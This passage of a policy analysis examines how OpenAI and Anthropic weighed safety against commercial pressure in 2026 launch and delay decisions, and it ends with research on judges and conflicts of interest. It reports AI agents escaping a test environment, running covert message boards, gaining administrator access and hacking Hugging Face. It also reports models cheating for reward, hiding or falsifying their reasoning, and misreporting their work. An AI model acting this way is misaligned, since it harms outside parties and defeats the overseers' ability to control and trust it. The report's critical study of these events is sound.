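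Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI responded to the rating by creating a programme to give vetted security professionals access to the riskier abilities, and by delaying full access for customers who wanted to run the model automatically at large scale. The dispute is about different safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the Preparedness Framework required those safeguards for any model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had launched without them. SB 53, which had been in force for about five weeks, requires developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed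 only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's interpretation makes some practical sense, because a model that can break into a computer but cannot pursue a plan for long is less likely to escape or sabotage research. OpenAI also published the interpretation, so critics could challenge it. But it did so in the document that announced the launch, when it already knew the model's scores. A clarification written months earlier would have been much more convincing.

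OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty is harder to defend. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence, because it could not rule that out. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason not to require the safeguards. If it had applied the same caution to autonomy, it might have had to treat the model as autonomous too.

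The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI's cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found that the model kept making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the new model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on measures of autonomous work.

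The interpretation also affected what internal safeguards OpenAI needed. OpenAI monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would probably have had to improve that monitoring first.

OpenAI made a similar judgement about known weaknesses in its safeguards against misuse. Expert attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards, and found six that worked on every test request. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the six were "not blocking" because it had other safeguards, and promised to fix them. It may have been right, since another safeguard can still catch a user who gets past one. But outsiders cannot tell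 what would have stopped the launch unless a company says in advance how many universal jailbreaks it will tolerate, or how hard they must be to find.

No public ruling has settled whether OpenAI broke the law. The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By September, OpenAI had still not added its clarification to the framework, according to Not For Private Gain.

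The Midas Project's later complaint about missing risk assessments covers the launches of a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 itself and Astra. The group says OpenAI published none of the risk levels that its Frontier Governance Framework requires in four categories, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian news report. OpenAI says it complies with the law. It did assess the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it says remains the basis of its approach. But the Midas Project points out that this older framework has no separate category for loss of control.

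### Continuing the tests before the Hugging Face breach

In the GPT-5.3-Codex report, OpenAI warned that strong hacking ability could make it easier for a model to escape or cause damage from inside the company. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) is the main source for the decisions that preceded the attack.

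The models were working as agents, able to use software tools and carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The test ran in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | They did not recognise how significant this was, and testing continued |
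| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by the agents crashed an internal server | An alert the next day started an investigation |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server's software | They took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes |
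| 7 July | The fixes were in place | They resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents found a new way to exchange messages | Nobody intervened |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI found evidence of its models' involvement on 20 July |

Nobody is known to have objected to continuing, so these decisions were not strictly overrides. The failure was partly due to poor communication. The responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but more than a week later its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. A rule about which reasons leaders may consider doesn't help if they don't know about the warning they should be weighing.

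The advice of 27 June also put the burden of proof in the wrong place. Staff concluded that they did not have to stop, when it would have been safer to ask whether they understood the agents' behaviour well enough to continue. The decision of 7 July had a similar weakness. The security team had closed the routes it knew about, but nobody had dealt with the reason the agents kept looking for ways out. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Clearing the message board was a side effect of rebuilding the server, according to OpenAI, and the agents replaced the board in a day.

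It is unclear whether commercial pressure affected these events. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it had no launch date to meet. California's attorney general blames a culture that puts growth first, but the known facts are also consistent with a few on-call staff misjudging an unfamiliar warning. OpenAI also had a safety reason to continue, because it uses these evaluations to decide what protection a model needs before release. Someone could therefore have defended the resumption even under a safety-only rule. A good reply would have been that a delay of a few weeks loses very little information, while an escape can harm people who never agreed to the test.

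There is little independent evidence about the earlier decisions. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis therefore does not examine the advice of 27 June or the response to the crash. Not For Private Gain says that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier escapes. It also quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

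OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI adds that the models were running without the protections used in its products, which would have flagged the activity as unsafe. This is reassuring about the products, but it also means that OpenAI had a working defence and did not use it in its most dangerous tests.

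Rules about releases may not cover any of these decisions. The breach fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Next Web also reported that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the prototype. The Preparedness Framework covers internal deployment, but as OpenAI interpreted it in February, the framework's safeguards against a misbehaving model apply only if the model also has long-range autonomy, which the company had no robust way to measure.

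California is trying to close this gap through the courts. In October, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. The state sued in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", the Los Angeles Times reported. It wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make the company give up profits from the practices in question, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

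The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation and says the company has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI replies that it has investigated the attack openly, commissioned an independent report and strengthened its safeguards. It says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That is a fair point about the industry, but it doesn't explain why the evaluation continued after 27 June.

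### How the pressure takes effect

The public record contains no statement from a decision-maker in any of these cases that revenue outweighed safety. Where there was pressure, it affected the schedule, whether a review was needed, what evidence was required to stop, or how the rule was interpreted. A reviewer can look for each of these effects without having to prove a motive.

| Form | Where it appeared | What a reviewer can check |
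|---|---|---|
| The company sets the date before the tests | GPT-4o in 2024, and possibly Bard | When the company chose the date, and when the results arrived |
| Someone skips the review or declares it unnecessary | GPT-4 in India, Bard and, if the accounts are right, GPT-4 Turbo | Who granted the exemption, and on whose advice |
| Objectors have to prove danger | The April 2025 update and the advice of 27 June | What evidence would have been enough to stop |
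| The company reinterprets a threshold | GPT-5.3-Codex | What the wording meant to staff before they saw the results |

Every row could have an innocent explanation. Companies need schedules, lawyers can be right that a review isn't required, and frameworks do contain ambiguous sentences. The order of events is often the best way to tell whether the innocent explanation is true. A company that clarifies a threshold in January and tests a model against it in March has followed its rule, whatever result its executives hoped for. If it tests the model first, the clarification may still be honest, but the people writing it know which reading will let them launch.

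## Releases and training runs that were held back

AI companies also delay models, sometimes at a high cost, and these decisions are as hard for outsiders to check as decisions to rush a release. When a company says it delayed a model for safety, it is usually the only source for when it would otherwise have released the model. It may also have had other reasons to wait, such as a shortage of chips or a product that didn't work yet.

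### Early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive writing. It released the full model nine months later. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-2 was harmless in hindsight but that the concern was reasonable, because OpenAI didn't know what it had built. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it lost little by waiting.

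Anthropic probably lost much more by holding back the first Claude. It finished training the model in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, and decided to keep testing it instead of launching it. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei wanted to avoid setting off a race to build more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars, though it also earned the company a lasting reputation for caution. Amodei suspected he had been right but called the matter "not totally clear-cut".

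Two years later Anthropic held back another model, for reasons apparently unrelated to safety. It had promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024, then removed the date from its website. Amodei said only that the model would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*.

Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had finished its new Opus model and that it performed well. Anthropic used it to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a smaller model that was much cheaper to run. A million tokens (word fragments) of output cost customers $75 from the previous Opus and $15 from Sonnet, so few would have needed a new Opus once Sonnet was nearly as good. Other reports attributed the lack of a release to disappointing training results across the industry.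 If Anthropic had claimed that the new Opus was too dangerous to release, outsiders would have had little evidence to dispute the claim.

### The committee's two requests

The best evidence of a delay at OpenAI that management did not choose is testimony in Musk's lawsuit by Zico Kolter, who chairs the company's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, he said, it had asked for more information before its final review, which had also delayed the model. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that Kolter reported no pushback.

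Kolter was under oath, which makes his account more reliable than a press release. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, when or why the committee intervened, how long the delays lasted or what they cost. He could have been describing a two-day wait for a missing report or two months spent rebuilding safeguards.

The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that management could easily accept. A case in which the committee prevailed over executives' objections would be better evidence of its independence.

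The informal requests may matter as much as the formal ones. A committee that won't finish its review without the data can delay a launch without using its power to halt one, which gives staff a reason to prepare the data earlier next time. Kolter's testimony came before the Hugging Face attack, so his two cases don't include the pauses that followed it. OpenAI's main announcements about those pauses don't mention the committee.

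### Four months of Mythos

Anthropic had trained its first Mythos model by February 2026 but did not offer a model of that class to the public until June. In April it announced the model and gave access to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let the partners find and repair flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them.

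Amodei gave the full timeline only in October, in a public argument with Nathan Calvin of Encode. Calvin had listed nine things Anthropic had done, including buying vast amounts of computing power and changing its safety commitments, and suggested that Anthropic's staff would have condemned OpenAI for doing the same. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that, besides the Mythos delay, Amodei mentioned turning away firms controlled from China.

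He said the release was delayed because the safeguards against cyberattacks weren't ready. Mowshowitz thought an open release would have given anyone with a credit card a supply of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to techtrenches.dev, a software developer's blog highly critical of Anthropic, Amodei said the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

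Outsiders can verify part of this. The restriction was public from April, and the partners could see for themselves what the model did. Mowshowitz acknowledges taking Anthropic's word about the danger, but argues that a false claim would have backfired quickly because the company had shown real bugs and recruited the largest security firms. This is good evidence that Mythos was dangerous, but it doesn't confirm when Anthropic finished training the model.

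The delay was also probably shorter than four months, because every model needs some testing and preparation between the end of training and a general release. If that would have taken six weeks anyway, safety concerns added about eleven weeks.

A shortage of computing power could also explain some of the delay. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for not having enough chips to serve the public. Serving fifty partners takes far fewer chips than serving millions of customers, so either a chip shortage or worry about hackers could have led to the restricted launch. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing how much computing capacity it had in April and which safeguards it added before June.

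A share sale seems to explain the end of the delay better than its beginning. On 1 June Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the American securities regulator, and a successful new product would have helped it attract investors. No public evidence shows that the share sale affected the release date.

Government pressure came after the delay had ended, so it can't explain the delay. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-June that the US government had flagged Anthropic models as dangerous and that they had gone offline, in a dispute over a way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem minor and said that rival models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Dozens of security executives called the ability to find such flaws a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. The dispute does show that the safeguards' readiness was Anthropic's judgement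 and that the government could disagree.

### OpenAI's pauses

After OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Projects could resume once they met stricter rules. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

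OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, describing it in the past tense, so the public learned of it only after it had ended. The company said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber abilities, so it slowed the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the Preparedness Framework required this. OpenAI had published that rule more than a year earlier, before it knew anything about Astra, which makes its stated reason for the delay more credible.

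The length of the delay is still unclear. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra had been "delayed a certain number of weeks", first because of the general pause and then for extra safety work. OpenAI had never published the original release date. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that, even on 1 September, the company would not say when Astra would be broadly available.

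OpenAI reports that Astra, the model it eventually released, refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests with attempted jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But these figures compare two different models. To show what the extra weeks achieved, OpenAI would have to publish Astra's results from before and after the delay.

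The Hugging Face attack also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to slow down, since a second attack would have alarmed customers and regulators. A commercial motive doesn't make the pause less useful, but if the company mainly feared another scandal, its caution may fade as people forget the first one.

A second pause followed in September, when OpenAI said it would halt all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had triggered the pause by getting past a network filter on 20 September and questioning an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, OpenAI was responding to incidents. It set no date for resuming, and only OpenAI could judge whether its condition had been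 met.

On 28 September, OpenAI was reported to have also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which The Wall Street Journal said the company had planned to release in October. KTVU reported in *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Tests had found problems with whether the model stayed within the scope of its task and accurately told users what it had done.

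Those safety problems are also product defects. A business won't want an agent that ignores its instructions and misreports its work, even if nobody outside the business is in danger. A company interested only in sales might therefore have shelved the model too. The September pause may also have made it hard to retrain the model in time for October.

On the other hand, Anthropic had launched a new Opus model six days earlier, which gave OpenAI a reason to hurry. OpenAI also gave up a planned launch that was weeks away, which it would be unlikely to do for publicity alone. But it has since reported tests on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the only loss may have been the wait for the next version.

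The outside experts in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker refusing to sell cars whose brakes sometimes fail. But he noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford's AI governance programme pointed out that OpenAI hadn't defined what staying within scope meant, and wanted independent oversight of such decisions.

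### Anthropic's next model

Anthropic has not always been open about its own pauses. In August it said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Within two weeks it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one involving Mythos 5 (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

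Anthropic next delayed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It moved the start for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He said on 30 November that no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

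Anthropic says that during the delay it has moved dozens of technical staff to security and alignment work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also says it has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These details make it more plausible that the delay is real, though outsiders cannot count the fixes or judge how serious the issues were.

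Protecting the weights also serves Anthropic's business, because a thief who copied them could use or sell the model without paying for its development. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to guard against the theft of weights and intellectual property. Alignment featured more prominently in Amodei's essay, which appeared 11 days after the shares began trading. techtrenches.dev treats the two disclosures as describing the same delay, which it says was presented to investors as a risk and later to the public as leadership.

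Other evidence supports part of that criticism. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, as one would expect in a document written for investors. But the share sale does not explain the delay well, because Anthropic had to warn prospective buyers that slower training could hurt revenue.

The delay didn't interrupt sales. In a draft of the prospectus, Anthropic described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It still launched updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before the listing, according to techtrenches.dev. Pretraining can take months and further training follows, so starting a model six weeks late doesn't reduce revenue until long after the announcement.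 In the meantime, the company may be able to use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A major index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some new models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with development, and that Amodei called the resulting delays costly. According to techtrenches.dev, the hold on some newer models will last until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse. The company has continued to update Mythos and Fable, so the hold is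 narrower than the Scripps headline suggests. Outsiders cannot work out its length or cost without a list of the affected models and their planned release dates.

### Doubts among the staff

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

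The sources said that during reinforcement learning, more capable models become better at earning rewards by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid that reasoning or made it misleading. A company with these problems may be unable to tell whether a delay has made its model safer.

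Researchers and other employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Several said that executives no longer grasped how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and cited its pretraining delay.

The account is good evidence that the debate exists, because so many sources described it and neither company denied it in its reply. It is weak evidence of how common the doubts are, because Anthropic alone has thousands of employees and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist than satisfied ones. The sources feared what executives would do, but they did not describe a launch that executives had forced through. The models they discussed were still unreleased, so the companies were holding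 back at that point.

Neither reply included a test that could show the employees' fear was justified. According to the replies, new requirements "could" slow releases and Anthropic "may" hold back. If either company had named a model that it would not release until a stated safeguard worked, its staff could have checked whether it kept its word.

### Keeping a model inside the company

One option both companies are discussing is to reserve their most capable models for internal use. Outside criminals couldn't simply buy access, the company wouldn't have to defend against millions of users looking for jailbreaks, and it could shut the model down without disrupting customers.

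Internal use doesn't remove the danger that the model itself will cause harm. The prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal model, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Thieves and insiders remain a threat, and limits on access are hard to enforce. According to techtrenches.dev, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the model's restricted release.

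A model can also speed up AI development without being released. techtrenches.dev reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress probably came from the company's own use of AI. A developer that withholds its best model from customers but uses it to build the next one has slowed its sales while still competing to develop more capable AI. Anthropic addresses this problem by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI development, but it exempts safety and security work and decides for itself what qualifies. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic has not promised to publish a log of how it uses the model during those days.

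Outsiders also learn less about an internal model, because customers and independent researchers cannot test it. In August Anthropic disclosed a model stronger than its public ones, called "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was less confident in its risk assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. Any danger from the model could also affect people who would never use it.

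Finally, internal use concentrates the benefits, because the developer can still use the model to make discoveries and improve its products while the public loses whatever good a wider release would have done. Big Technology raised a similar concern about Mythos, asking who gains when only a few already dominant companies can use the best systems. A safety-only rule that covers only releases could therefore favour internal deployment too readily.

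### Telling a safety delay from another delay

techtrenches.dev makes the basic objection about Anthropic's pretraining. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, nobody will see the day training starts, and Anthropic decides when its security work is good enough. A company could therefore miss a deadline for technical reasons and present the result as restraint. It could also plan for January all along and claim to have moved the date from November.

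One argument that the delay was real is that Anthropic disclosed it in its prospectus. Under American securities law, people who buy the shares can sue the company over a materially false statement there, generally without proving that it meant to deceive them. Inventing a delay would have created a legal risk for very little benefit. techtrenches.dev accepts this argument and believes that Anthropic did delay something. But the disclosure is weaker evidence of the reason for the delay, because an investor would struggle to prove that the company cared more about its intellectual property than about public safety.

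METR may have been able to see more. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and the company had decided on the delay by 26 October. But METR's main findings concern the speed of AI progress, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

The cases from 2026 differ in how much an outsider can check:

| Delay | Length | What else could explain it | Best outside evidence |
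|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI committee's two requests | Unknown | Unknown | Sworn testimony, without details |
| Mythos | About four months from training to public release | Shortage of chips, publicity | Partners who used the model from April |
| OpenAI's summer pause | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | Fear of another scandal | The attack that preceded it |
| Astra | "A certain number of weeks" | The same fear | A rule published in 2025 |
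| OpenAI's September pause | Open-ended when announced | Incidents involving government websites | Press reports of the incidents |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | A defective product | A reported October launch date |
| Anthropic's pretraining | At least six weeks | Protecting intellectual property | Disclosure in a prospectus |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases | Open-ended | Unknown | None beyond the company's account |

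None of these alternative explanations rules out a real concern for safety, since several reasons can operate at once. A company indifferent to public safety might well have protected its weights from theft, so the pretraining delay is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a danger that threatened only other people. Such a company would have had much less reason to keep a finished Mythos from paying customers for months, unless it lacked the chips to serve them.

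Knowing why a company delayed helps predict its next decision, even though the reason hardly matters to the people the delay protects. A company that waited because it was short of chips will launch when the chips arrive, whether or not its safeguards are ready.

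## What happens when a rule forbids weighing something the decider knows

A chief executive who may not consider revenue in a launch decision still knows the sales forecast. Whether the rule changes anything depends partly on whether people can set aside what they know. Researchers have tested this on judges, who have to do it as part of their job, and the results are mostly discouraging. Three American laws, which courts have enforced for decades, forbid officials to consider cost when they decide how much safety to require. The record of these laws is better, although cost still influenced decisions under all three.

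### Judges who have seen the evidence

Courts exclude some evidence because it misleads, and other evidence for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as keeping conversations between lawyers and clients private. When there is no jury, a judge may have to read evidence, exclude it, and then decide the case as if she had never seen it.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, gave written cases to 265 sitting judges at five training conferences. For each case, a control group read only the admissible facts, while other judges also read information they were supposed to ignore. In most of the cases, the judges themselves ruled on whether to exclude that information, and the results below count only the judges who excluded it.

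| What the judges had to ignore | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| A private offer to settle for $175,000 | Average award of $1.4 million | $612,000 |
| A private demand for $10 million | Average award of $808,000 | $2.2 million |
| A plaintiff admitting to his lawyer that he never asked for what he is suing over | 56% ruled for him | 29% |
| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | 49% convicted | 20% |
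| An injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award of $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Sentence of 78 months | Average of 85.9 months |
| What the police found in a search | 24% thought the search justified | 28% |
| A confession taken after the suspect had asked for a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% |

The last two differences are small enough to be chance, the one for fraud convictions is borderline, and the others are too large to dismiss.

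Wistrich and colleagues think that most of the judges tried to follow the rule and failed. The settlement cases make this more likely than the alternative, that the judges could have ignored the evidence and chose not to. A judge who acquitted the alleged rapist may have felt that justice required it, whatever the rule was. But a judge would not award less money to a man who has lost his arm out of a sense of justice, just because the man's lawyer privately asked for less.

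The experiment may understate the problem, because judges who found the evidence most persuasive could rule it admissible, which took them out of the comparison. But the cases were short and hypothetical, and one striking fact may matter less in a trial that lasts weeks. Some judges recognized their limits and wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case with the recorded admission. One drew and ticked an extra box labelled "recuse self".

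The two cases in which judges seemed to disregard what they knew are more useful to someone writing a rule. The samples were small, and the search study had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference. But Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, ran three further experiments on searches with 900 judges, who again ruled much the same way whether or not they knew what the police had found. In a 2016 study by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, however, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, knowing about an accident did bias judges' views of whether someone had been careless.

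Wistrich and colleagues suggest two explanations for the exceptions. One is that higher courts often review rulings on searches and guilty verdicts but rarely overturn awards for pain and suffering, and acquittals are usually final. The other is that judges may decide search cases by rules of thumb, for example that an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs is not enough. A judge applying a rule of thumb has less use for the forbidden fact than one forming an overall impression. Two cases are too few to firmly establish either explanation.

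Their main advice doesn't depend on which explanation is right. They recommend that one judge handle the settlement talks and another try the case, so that the trial judge never hears the demand. They also prefer clear rules of evidence to flexible ones. If a judge may admit an old conviction when it is relevant enough, lawyers will show her old convictions, and she will have seen them even if she excludes them.

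### Jurors and the reason for the rule

Steblay and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that telling jurors to ignore evidence did not eliminate its effect on their verdicts. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes their description of the remaining effect as small but "quite robust". Jurors may resent the order, misunderstand it, or have already built the evidence into their story of the crime. Later researchers have assumed the problem exists and looked for remedies. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* tested several methods drawn from psychology.

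One simple remedy is to explain the exclusion. Steblay and colleagues found that this may increase compliance, though the kind of explanation seems to matter. When the evidence was against the defendant, the instruction to ignore it worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said that the police had obtained it illegally. Jurors probably find it easier to ignore something that might be false than something they believe but are forbidden to use.

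Nobody at the company doubts that the revenue in a sales forecast is real, so an executive may think a rule that forbids considering it, without saying why, is only a formality. She has a better reason to comply if the rule explains how revenue distorts estimates of risk.

### When the decider has a stake

The judges and jurors had nothing to gain from their verdicts. When people have a stake in a decision, their interest can also affect how they read the permitted evidence.

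In a 1995 experiment by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of students negotiated a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. Both students read the same documents and predicted what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Those playing the plaintiff predicted about $18,600 more than those playing the defendant, and 72% of pairs settled. When students learned their side only after reading the documents, the gap fell to about $6,900 and 94% settled. The students had the same interests in both versions, but in the second they didn't yet know those interests when they first interpreted the evidence.

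Professional training doesn't seem to solve this. In 2002 Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described a study in which 139 auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those told to imagine that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to accept its accounts than those told to imagine working for an outside investor, even though they had no fees at stake, as auditors with real clients do.

The usual remedy is disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make advice worse. In their experiment, people estimated the value of a jar of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance. They were advised by someone who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When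 these advisers kept their interest secret, they suggested about $20 on average, and the estimates averaged about $17. When they disclosed it, they suggested about $24, and the estimates rose to about $18. The estimators discounted the advice more after disclosure, but not by enough to offset the increase in the advisers' suggestions.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) argue that advisers inflate their advice because they expect it to be discounted and because they feel morally freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning.

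Other experiments have produced different results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the harm. But they argue that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In medicine and most other fields, a biased adviser usually believes what she says. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again used jars of coins to study advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

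This evidence concerns advice to strangers, so it applies only loosely to a release decision. But a board that hears a launch recommendation from an executive with $20 billion in shares is in a similar position to the estimators. It knows about the shares but not how much to discount the recommendation because of them.

### The ban on additives that cause cancer

Congress added the Delaney Clause to American food law in 1958. The clause forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. A similar clause for colourings followed in 1960. The FDA may judge whether a substance causes cancer, but once it has decided that one does, it cannot approve the substance, however small the risk or valuable the product.

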